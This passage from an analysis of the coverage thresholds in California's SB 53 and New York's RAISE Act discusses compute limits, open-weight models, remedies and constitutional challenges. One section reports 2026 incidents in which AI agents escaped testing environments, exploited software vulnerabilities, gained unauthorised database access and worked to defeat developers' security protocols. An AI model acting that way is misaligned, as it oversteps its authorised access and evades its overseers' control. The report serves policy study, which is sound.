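A biological design tool predicts or generates molecules such as proteins and DNA. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in Palo Alto, released one called Evo 2 in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, so its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Arc voluntarily left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, as a precaution against misuse, and neither state's law would have required it to disclose the omission.

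Such tools use too little compute to be covered by the laws, and a model that outputs only DNA is probably not "designed for generality of output" either, even if biologists call it a foundation model. Much smaller systems can also be dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a drug-design system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The experiment shows that designing such chemicals can be easy, but making and delivering them would still be hard.

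### Frontier developers with little revenue

The fourth gap involves frontier models above the compute threshold. A well-funded lab with few sales can train one and remain in the lower tier, where neither act requires it to publish a safety framework or imposes civil penalties.

The gap is widest for a lab that uses its model only internally. Safe Superintelligence has said that its first product will be a safe superintelligence and that it will sell nothing until then. If it trained a frontier model and used it only internally, it would owe no transparency report, because that duty begins with deployment, and no summaries of internal risk, because only upper-tier developers must send those. It would still have the lower tier's other duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, but officials might not know that the model existed.

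### How a fixed line ages

Training methods improve, so a developer needs fewer operations each year to reach a given capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell a little less than threefold a year. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, also has an estimate of a faster fall, about sixfold a year.

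If the compute required for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, one that took 10^26 operations at the start takes 10^26 / *g*^*t* after *t* years. The table begins in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 figure.

| | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| October 2024 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
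| October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| October 2026 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A developer in October 2026 could reach the capability with about 4% of the original compute on the slower estimate, or less than 0.5% on the faster one. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, those runs would cost $2.6 million and $320,000, respectively.

The 2024 study estimates that the required compute halves every five to 14 months (95% interval). After three years, the requirement would be between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and the sixfold estimate falls just outside this range. The study measured how well models predict text, and their ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack may not improve at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many of the gains depend on scale and that progress for small models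 has been much slower than assumed. If that is right, models trained with little compute are catching up more slowly than the table suggests.

Another reason not to read the table too literally is that the capabilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations were still hypothetical in October 2023, because nobody had trained one. Legislators had no evidence that models become dangerous at that level.

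At a threefold annual gain in training efficiency, a model trained in October 2026 with just under 10^26 operations matches one that would have taken 27 times as many (2.7 × 10^27) with the methods of 2023. The exemption therefore covers more capable models than it would have in 2023, although legislators have not voted to expand it. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better methods, a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure.

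They also give reasons to raise a threshold over time. Models above it may turn out to be harmless, in which case regulators are wasting effort. As computing gets cheaper, developers with less money can reach the threshold, and the same duties are a heavier burden for them. Society may also become better at withstanding attacks, so a capability that was alarming in 2023 may be manageable later.

### How closely open-weight models follow

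How much the gaps matter depends on how capable the models below the thresholds are. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The institute's tests are more relevant here because developers can tune models to do well on familiar public benchmarks, and because cyberattacks are one of the dangers the statutes name.

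Training leading Chinese open-weight models has generally taken far less than 10^26 operations. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. Totals for 2026 models are less certain, because newer models are larger and developers rarely say how much reinforcement learning they did. A larger model could still stay below the threshold. One with 50 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need 9 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, and even if reinforcement learning used ten times that amount, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25.

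Better training methods alone cannot explain such a short lag. Suppose a closed model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train and an open-weight model matches it four months later with 10^25, a twentieth as much. If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.4 in four months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the factor is 1.8. Distillation may explain part of the remaining difference, and so may following other developers, since a developer that knows what worked elsewhere can skip the failed experiments. The open-weight model may also be weaker than its test scores suggest.

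The lag matters more for open-weight models than for ordinary products. Anyone who downloads the parameters can train away the model's refusals. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a new law could regulate only future releases.

### The case for watching only the largest models

Defenders of the narrow scope can accept all of this. They can argue that if a new danger appears first in the largest models, the state needs to monitor only those models to detect it early, and that the signs of that danger will already be known by the time cheaper models catch up.

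This argument depends on the warning arriving in time. If a developer discovered a danger in early January, its quarterly summary might not reach New York until 30 April, almost four months later. By Epoch's estimate, an open-weight model of similar ability could appear at about the same time. Epoch measures the lag between public releases, and developers often test and use a model internally before releasing it, so the state could have more warning than the estimate suggests. But it would still have to act on the information, and passing a law takes much longer than a few months.

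Four months may be enough time to prepare for some dangers. If a leading model finds a flaw in widely used software, its maker can often fix it within weeks, before attackers have an open-weight model that could find the same flaw. Four months is less likely to be enough for biological dangers, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to make than a software update.

The more technical defence is that compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should give regulators a view of models that might cause large-scale harm and make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. Evaluations would then guide the choice of safeguards, and a regulator could lift precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler add that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on training compute, and they expect other laws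 to address some of the risks from small models.

SB 53 follows part of this design. It uses compute to decide who must assess and disclose risks, and it does not require particular safeguards just because a model is large. But the second stage is weak, because upper-tier developers set the capability thresholds in their own frameworks. The design also depends on the other laws that Heim and Koessler rely on being in place.

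The filter argument also counts against a threshold as high as 10^26. A first filter should usually be set low enough to let in some harmless models, because the evaluations can dismiss those, while nobody looks again at a dangerous model that was left out. A high threshold is easier to defend where crossing it brings heavy duties, but most of the duties in these laws are light.

### The 2026 incidents as evidence about scope

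The incidents of 2026 seem to support defenders of the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, notes that models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. Random Lengths News refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The best-known cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic, both in the upper tier. No agent incident publicly traced to a small developer appears to have had comparable consequences.

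That pattern could arise because the danger is concentrated at large developers or because people look for incidents there more often. Large developers run far more agents than anyone else, keep detailed logs, and hire outsiders to investigate. They also run hacking tests on their own models, and several of the escapes happened during those tests. In late July, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April that a company with fewer records might never have found.

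Victims can detect an attack whoever is behind it, which reduces the bias. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried it out. If agents built on small models had been causing equally serious damage, some victims should have noticed. But a victim usually cannot tell which model an attacker used. OpenAI could trace the July attack because it had the agents' records, and the developer of an open-weight model has no such records when someone else runs the model on their own computer.

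The absence of reports proves little about how many serious incidents involved other developers' models. If only one in 20 such incidents becomes public with the model identified, and there were 40 in 2026, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no reports (0.95^40). The one-in-20 rate is a guess, but even at one in ten, an absence of reports would be compatible with a couple of dozen incidents.

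The bias is probably stronger for deliberate misuse. The recitals of the California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products, as well as agents working to defeat their developers' security protocols. A company that runs a chatbot can notice a suspicious conversation, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can ask it the same questions unobserved.

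The incidents therefore support covering the largest developers, which both laws already do, but they provide little evidence about whether covering only those developers is enough. If the UK institute's estimate holds, then between November 2026 and February 2027 open-weight models will match the cyber ability of the closed models available in July 2026. A year with few or no such incidents after that would be better evidence for the narrow scope, provided investigators can identify the models used in attacks.

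The statutes will not supply much of that evidence. Ziosi says that acting early risks entrenching bad policy, that acting late leaves society exposed, and that SB 53 aims to resolve this dilemma by generating evidence about AI risks. But almost all of that evidence will come from models above the threshold, so officials reviewing the threshold will know least about the models it excludes. Reports about smaller models are voluntary, and SB 53 requests them only from companies that already count as frontier developers.

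### Remedies and the gaps they would close

The table shows what the main proposals would do about each gap. None of them closes all four without a second change.

| Proposal | Efficient models | Distilled models | Specialised models | Low-revenue frontier developers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual official reviews | Only through a new law | Only through a new law | Only through a new law | Only through a new law | Delay |
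| Compute line of 10^25 | Some | Some | No | No | More developers to supervise |
| Separate line for biological models | No | No | Yes | No | Duties for small laboratories |
| Capability trigger | Yes | Yes | If the law drops the foundation-model requirement | If it replaces the revenue test | Testing, and later certainty |
| EU-style designation | Yes | Yes | No, if limited to general-purpose models | If it can assign the upper tier | Less predictability |
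| Research-spending test | If the developer spends enough | If the developer spends enough | Rarely | Mostly | Difficult accounting |

### The annual reviews

California's Department of Technology did not appear to have published its first recommendations by early December 2026, though they are due by 1 January 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the department can propose criteria based on what models can do, as well as new compute or revenue thresholds, so its review could in principle address any of the four gaps. The department must consult academics, companies, other government bodies and the open-source community.

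The November recommendations on AI safety are in a separate report, which the Government Operations Agency, the Department of Technology's parent agency, prepared under Newsom's September order. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says the report is aimed at major developers of advanced models and is not binding. The accounts by UA.News, CalMatters and Random Lengths News describe stronger duties and new state powers, but none mentions a change to the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds.

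Stronger duties for major developers would not close the gaps. Under the proposed shutdown power, for example, officials could order a company to stop running a model on its own servers, but there would be no single company they could order to shut down an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

Any recommendation will be slow to take effect. A bill passed in 2027 would normally come into force on 1 January 2028, a year after the department's report. By then, the compute needed for a given capability might have fallen by another factor of three to six. Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's risk management for years, which is a reason to take the first review seriously.

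New York's first review comes a year later, and the office that writes it does not have to examine the definitions. The office could use its rulemaking power to help with measurement, for instance by requiring upper-tier developers to disclose their compute totals. But the New York State Senate's text gives it no express power to extend the act to models below 10^26 operations.

### A lower line or a moving one

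The simplest change is to cut the threshold to the European Union's figure of 10^25 operations. This would cover Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. It would also put Nvidia in the upper tier, because training its Nemotron-4 340B model on 9 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. It would still not cover DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, QwQ-32B or Llama 3.3. Covering all four would require a threshold below 3 × 10^24 operations, an amount of compute that cost about $2 million at 2024 prices.

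Lowering the compute threshold tenfold would also help only temporarily. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, they will offset the reduction in about 25 months. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, they will do so in about 15.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more developers and many more models. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above that level by June 2025, and Kumar and Manning expected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, roughly twice their forecast for 10^26. The burden on small companies would be modest because the revenue test would keep them in the lower tier, where a transparency report is mostly a list of product facts. This also limits the benefit, since the change would produce useful information about risk only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

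Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but had doubts about its compute threshold. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, an article produced with AI assistance, says the company asked for a wider compute threshold in future. In its own, milder statement, Anthropic accepted 10^26 as a starting point and warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

A legislature could instead write a formula that changes the threshold every year, but it would first have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall. It should fall as methods improve if the purpose is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, and rise as the leading developers' training runs grow if the purpose is to cover those developers. Kumar and Manning's threshold, a tenth of the largest training run so far, would rise as the largest run grows. If that run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26, five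 times the present one.

SB 53 has both purposes. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, since 50 deaths are as bad in 2030 as in 2026, but its findings refer to companies at or behind the frontier. Keeping the threshold fixed avoids choosing between the two purposes, but it won't serve either one well for long.

### A separate line for biological models

Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, and training Evo 2 took about 20 times that many. Copying that threshold into state law would close much of the gap in coverage of specialised models, at least in biology.

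The drawback of a biological threshold at 10^23 operations is that it would cover universities and small biotechnology companies, because that much computing cost only about $70,000 in 2024. New York's exemption for academic research would exclude some of them. The existing duties also suit biological models poorly. A laboratory with little revenue would be in the lower tier, and it would have to list the languages that a DNA model supports in its transparency report but would not have to state whether the model can design a more harmful virus. A biological threshold would need its own duties, such as describing which dangerous sequences the developer removed from the training data.

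It may be easier to intervene later, when someone tries to turn a designed DNA sequence into a physical sample. They usually order it from a manufacturer, which can screen both orders and customers. Screening works whichever model produced the design, even an unregistered one. It is a good example of the complementary regulation that Heim and Koessler have in mind, but it does not help with chemicals or with laboratories that make their own DNA.

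### Capability triggers and designation

A capability trigger would apply the main duties to any model that passed a test of dangerous ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a realistic company network. This addresses efficient and distilled models most directly, because the duties would apply however the model acquired the ability. The UK institute's results show that outsiders can run such tests on open-weight models without the developer's help.

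Besides the fact that any test would come late, the main difficulty is deciding which models to test, so a low compute threshold would still be useful as a first filter. Evaluating every model in Kumar and Manning's range above 10^25 operations would cost $20 million to $60 million, assuming $200,000 per evaluation.

California is building some of the necessary institutions. According to Random Lengths News, SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. Independence would be very important if a test result decided whether a company had to comply. A METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors feel soft pressure to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reports. The November recommendations suggest the state could assign evaluators itself.

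A test result can also go out of date after release, because anyone can improve an open-weight model with further training. A model that failed the test in March might pass it in September. The law would have to say whether the original developer then acquired new duties, and the developer could reasonably object to duties that resulted from other people's changes.

Designation lets an official decide whether a model is covered, as the EU's AI Act does for models below 10^25 operations. A regulator with this power could have designated DeepSeek-V3 despite its low compute. Designating Evo 2 would have been much harder, because the European rules apply to general-purpose models.

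Designation is well suited to a handful of unexpectedly capable models. It costs less than testing every model, and the regulator would never contact most companies below the threshold. Those companies would lose some certainty, because staying below the threshold would no longer guarantee an exemption. Designation also usually comes after release, which is late for an open-weight model, but it could still cover the developer's next version and its incident reporting. Neither state's regulator has this power unless the legislature grants it, and California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 in September 2025.

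### Entity-based regulation

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating developers based on characteristics of the company, mainly its spending on AI research and development. Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. Ball is a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi.

Supporters of a spending test argue that many of the worst risks arise from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company can protect its model weights badly, use an unreleased model carelessly, or let AI systems do research with little supervision. The compute used in one training run is also becoming a poorer guide to capability, as developers rely more on reinforcement learning and on giving models more time to reason. A spending test would still spare start-ups, which cannot afford frontier research.

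A test set at $1 billion a year in research spending would largely close the revenue gap. A lab that had raised $3 billion and was spending $1.2 billion a year on research would be subject to the full duties before it sold anything. The test would also cover small and distilled models made by the leading companies, because the duties would apply to the company and could extend to everything it builds.

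A threshold based on annual research spending would do much less to cover efficient developers outside the large companies. A small team that distilled a strong model for a few million dollars would be exempt, and so would the Arc Institute's biologists. It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek would be. Its figure of $5.6 million for V3 covers only the official training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or chip purchases, so its annual research spending must be much higher. The public doesn't know how much higher, and a state regulator would struggle to find out.

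The accounting would be difficult for American companies too. Public companies report their total spending on research and development, but usually not how much of it goes to AI. The law would need to specify whether a data centre counts as research spending if half its use is serving customers, and whether the cost of a chip counts in the year of purchase or over its working life. A carmaker that spent $1 billion on self-driving software would also meet a pure spending test, though it poses none of the risks that SB 53 describes. Requiring that the company also develop foundation models would exclude most such cases.

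In a related proposal, California's November report recommends that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters. That figure would cover a company's activities as a whole, and could reveal that a lab was using AI to build better AI long before any model reached the public.

A smaller step in the same direction would be to restore the rule in SB 53's July 2025 text that extended a covered developer's duties to its smaller foundation models unless it publicly justified excluding them. This would add no new companies and would require little paperwork for plainly harmless models. It would cover efficient and distilled models made by the five or so developers already in the upper tier. Both laws would still exclude an open-weight model from a company that has never crossed 10^26 operations.

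## Claims that the thresholds single out particular firms

When a law covers about five developers, some critics are likely to say the thresholds penalise a few companies for succeeding, and others that the largest labs shaped the rules to suit themselves and hold back everyone else. Both complaints can be partly true, because a law that costs a company money can still help it if its rivals lose more.

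### Singled out for success

Trade groups made a mild version of the first complaint in 2025, when they objected to SB 53's focus on large developers. OpenAI made a stronger one in November 2026, after California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

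OpenAI's complaint is about enforcement and has little to do with the thresholds. Bonta alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on a company's size or revenue.

Neither statute names a company or bases its coverage on past conduct, and any developer can enter or leave the upper tier. The claim that the thresholds single out firms is stronger against the revenue test than against the compute test. If two labs trained identical models, the one with $600 million in revenue would need a safety framework, while the one with $400 million would not. That is a reasonable criticism of the policy, but courts rarely find such differences unconstitutional.

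### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied on X to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of advanced AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that it had favoured exempting smaller companies.

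The claim about a frenzy is hard to sustain. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic did endorse SB 53, but that one endorsement cannot account for so many bills. Most of that year's bills concerned other matters, such as deepfakes and chatbots that pose as people, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

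The claim about start-ups also fits the text poorly, since neither law imposes more than the lower tier's short list of duties on a start-up until its revenue passes $500 million.

A law that exempts small firms can still favour large ones indirectly. Compliance is largely a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of revenue from firms that have just crossed the threshold. The $7 million a year assumed earlier is 1.4% of revenue for a lab that has just passed $500 million, but 0.014% for one with $50 billion. Large customers may also start asking every supplier for the documents that the law requires only from large developers. Once a state has an office and rules in place, a later legislature can lower the threshold more easily than it could have passed the original law.

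None of these effects looks large now. A cost of 1.4% would not stop many labs from growing, and the other two depend on decisions that customers and legislators have not yet made.

Anthropic could gain more against its established rivals than against start-ups, because competitors that had published less about safety had to publish more. However, any such advantage would come from the disclosure that the legislature wanted.

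The text is better evidence of a different kind of capture, in which large companies get weaker rules for themselves. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 removed annual audits and freed large developers from duties for their models below 10^26 operations. Both changes help the companies the law covers, but not start-ups below the revenue line. The public record does not show which company obtained which change, and Anthropic's earlier $100 million proposal does not prove that Anthropic obtained the revenue test.

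### Equal protection and the "class of one"

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act in court as of early December 2026. The court decisions below concern other statutes, so any conclusions drawn from them about the two AI laws are predictions.

The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws. For ordinary business regulation, courts apply a lenient test called rational basis. A distinction survives if anyone can conceive of a legitimate reason for it, whether or not legislators had that reason in mind.

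In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court confirmed that one person can bring an equal protection claim as a "class of one". An Illinois village had demanded a 33-foot easement from Grace Olech before it would connect her home to the water supply, though it asked other owners for only 15 feet. She could sue because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same position and had no rational basis for doing so.

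A large AI developer could probably show that the law treats it differently, but it would struggle to show that no rational basis existed. California could argue that companies with more than $500 million in revenue can better afford the paperwork and tend to have more users. The Supreme Court has upheld much narrower distinctions. In *City of New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), it upheld a ban on pushcart food vendors in the French Quarter that exempted only the two vendors who had operated there for at least eight years.

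The closest modern case is *Olson v. California* (2024). Uber and Postmates argued that a California law on who counts as an employee targeted them while exempting similar businesses, and they pointed to hostile remarks by the bill's sponsor. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let their equal protection claim proceed. A larger panel then rejected it because the legislature had plausible reasons for treating ride and delivery companies differently. An equal protection challenge to SB 53 would go to the same court and would very likely fail.

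### Bills of attainder

The Constitution forbids states from passing bills of attainder, which are laws that punish an identifiable person or group without a trial. A challenger must therefore show that the law both singles it out and punishes it.

The leading case is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress passed a law that named him and placed his presidential papers and tapes in government custody. The Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2. It called Nixon "a legitimate class of one" because his papers were the only ones in danger of destruction. It also found that the law did not punish him, after considering whether it resembled historical punishments, whether it served a purpose other than punishment, and whether legislators had meant to punish.

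Companies sometimes win these cases. In 2000, New York passed a law that named the utility Consolidated Edison, declared that it had failed to take reasonable care, and barred it from charging customers for the cost of an outage at its Indian Point 2 nuclear plant. The federal appeals court for New York struck the law down in *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002).

SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties on future conduct, and a developer pays a penalty only if it violates them. Attainder is probably the weakest of the federal claims against the two statutes.

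### State bans on special legislation

Many state constitutions restrict special laws, which apply to particular people or companies instead of a general class. California's constitution invalidates a special statute wherever a general one could apply. The state's supreme court set out the usual test in *City of Pasadena v. Stimson* (1891). A law is general if it applies equally to everyone in a class that rests on a natural, intrinsic or constitutional distinction, and special if legislators selected the class arbitrarily. In practice, this test is much the same as rational basis review, so SB 53 would probably pass.

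New York's constitution prohibits private or local bills on certain subjects, including bills that give a company an exclusive privilege. The RAISE Act mainly imposes burdens, so a challenger would have to argue that its exemption for smaller developers is such a privilege. *Hotel Dorset Co. v. Trust for Cultural Resources* (1978) makes that even harder. New York's highest court upheld a financing law that legislators had drafted with the Museum of Modern Art in mind, because the law described its beneficiaries in general terms and other institutions could qualify later.

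### Burdens on a few speakers

A First Amendment challenge is a more serious risk, because courts can apply a much stricter test than rational basis. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that publications used. The first $100,000 of paper and ink each year was exempt, so in 1974 only 11 publishers, with 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed anything. One company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court wrote that the tax had begun to resemble "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers".

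The Court extended the principle in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), striking down a tax that Arkansas imposed on general-interest magazines but not on religious, professional, trade or sports journals. Officials had to read a magazine to decide whether it owed the tax. The Court then limited both cases in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), holding that a state may treat speakers differently if the difference neither aims at particular ideas nor threatens to suppress them.

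The two AI laws differ from Minnesota's tax on 11 publishers, although their upper tier is similarly small, at about five developers. They don't tax speech, and the size of a training run has nothing to do with a model's opinions. A state could also argue that frontier models carry special dangers that justify special treatment. That defence suits the compute test better than the revenue test, because revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A court would probably uphold both tests, but a developer with a good free-speech argument on another point could use the revenue test to support it.

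A developer's more promising argument is that the laws force it to speak. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's X sues New York* describes a 2025 suit against a New York law that makes social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. X quoted two sponsors who had accused the company and Musk of a "disturbing record". Such remarks could help a company show that it was singled out. Federal judges had already partly blocked a nearly identical California law. That law also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, but the judges based their decision on what it made companies say.

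xAI is making a similar argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data. It claims compelled speech, a taking of trade secrets and unconstitutional vagueness. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, and xAI appealed. The wiki page AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls the March decision the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. That goes a little too far, because the judge only declined to block the law while the case continues.

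Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the appeal matters for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The trial judge applied an intermediate test, and California wants rational basis review. A broad appeals court ruling that applied strict scrutiny would put almost any duty to disclose at risk. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, expects the state to win.

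The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had published no decision ten days later, according to the blog post *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 has no revenue or compute threshold, so the ruling may decide how far a state can compel disclosure but leave open which firms it may single out.

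The climate decision is only partly reassuring for California. The Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. California's financial-risk law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as SB 53. SB 53's incident reports resemble the emissions reports that the court allowed, because they state what happened, but a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the financial-risk reports that the court blocked. If a court ever strikes down part of SB 53, it seems more likely to strike down the risk assessments than the thresholds.

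### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Courts may also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The Supreme Court applied both ideas in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the pork its residents ate came from other states. The Court upheld the ban and refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws that control conduct elsewhere, although the justices disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits.

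Discrimination would be especially hard to prove against California, because most of the companies in SB 53's upper tier are based there. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that the state attracted in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026).

New York is in a weaker position because the known upper-tier developers have their headquarters elsewhere, but *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) helps the state. Maryland barred oil producers and refiners from running petrol stations, and because no company produced or refined oil in Maryland, the ban affected only out-of-state companies. The Supreme Court upheld it because out-of-state companies that did not refine oil could still compete with local ones. The exemption for New York's own universities is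 more vulnerable, but a court could strike it down and leave the rest of the act in force.

xAI raised a Commerce Clause argument in April 2026 against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It objected that the law applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains. After *Ross*, that argument would need strong evidence of a real burden. A safety framework that a developer writes once and publishes everywhere would not supply much.

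### Maryland's Walmart law

Maryland's Fair Share Health Care Fund Act is the nearest precedent for general thresholds that reach particular companies. Legislators enacted it over the governor's veto in January 2006. It required employers with at least 10,000 workers in Maryland to spend at least 8% of payroll (6% for non-profits) on those workers' health care or pay the state the difference.

Four employers were large enough for the law to cover. Johns Hopkins University met the lower rate, and the supermarket chain Giant Food spent more than 8%. Legislators had written a special way of counting wages that spared the defence company Northrop Grumman. Everyone involved understood that only Walmart would be affected.

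The Retail Industry Leaders Association, which represented Walmart and other chains, sued James Fielder, the state's labour secretary. The trial judge rejected its equal protection claim, finding a rational basis for the lines the law drew even though they affected essentially one company. But he struck down the law because ERISA, a 1974 federal statute on employee benefits, overrides state laws that "relate to" employers' benefit plans.

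In *RILA v. Fielder* (2007), a federal appeals court agreed about ERISA by two votes to one. Maryland argued that its law was only a tax, because an employer could pay the state and leave its health plan alone. An employer with a payroll of $300 million that spent $18 million on health care would owe the state $6 million and gain nothing by paying it. Spending the same $6 million on its own workers would at least help it recruit and keep them. The majority concluded that any rational employer would change its health plan, so the law in effect dictated what the plan had to provide.

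The Maryland case suggests that narrow coverage is a smaller legal danger than a conflicting federal statute. SB 53 and the RAISE Act look safer than the Maryland law from objections to narrow coverage, since they already reach several companies and more are likely to qualify. Whether they face a conflicting federal statute depends on Congress, which has not passed anything like ERISA for frontier AI.

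### The executive order and the Justice Department

President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

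Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. CBS News reported, citing her memo, that the task force would argue that state laws were unlawful, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal regulations. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that Congress had overridden state laws on airline prices and car emissions, whereas the administration was seeking uniformity through lawsuits alone.

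In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado, arguing that the state's AI law violated equal protection by encouraging discrimination based on race, sex and religion. That argument has no obvious application to a law that classifies companies by compute and revenue. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled. A month later, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law. That overlooks the Colorado case, although the department joined an existing suit there rather than filing its own.

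The task force no longer exists as a separate body. A memorandum of 13 October 2026 created a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the old unit's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body can still coordinate civil suits. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its main aims as countering misuse by foreign states and criminals, protecting American technology and supporting innovation. A suit against California or New York remains possible, but that no longer looks like the unit's main purpose.

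On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's original act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that the commission has this power. No court has ruled on the theory.

### Pre-emption by Congress

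Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

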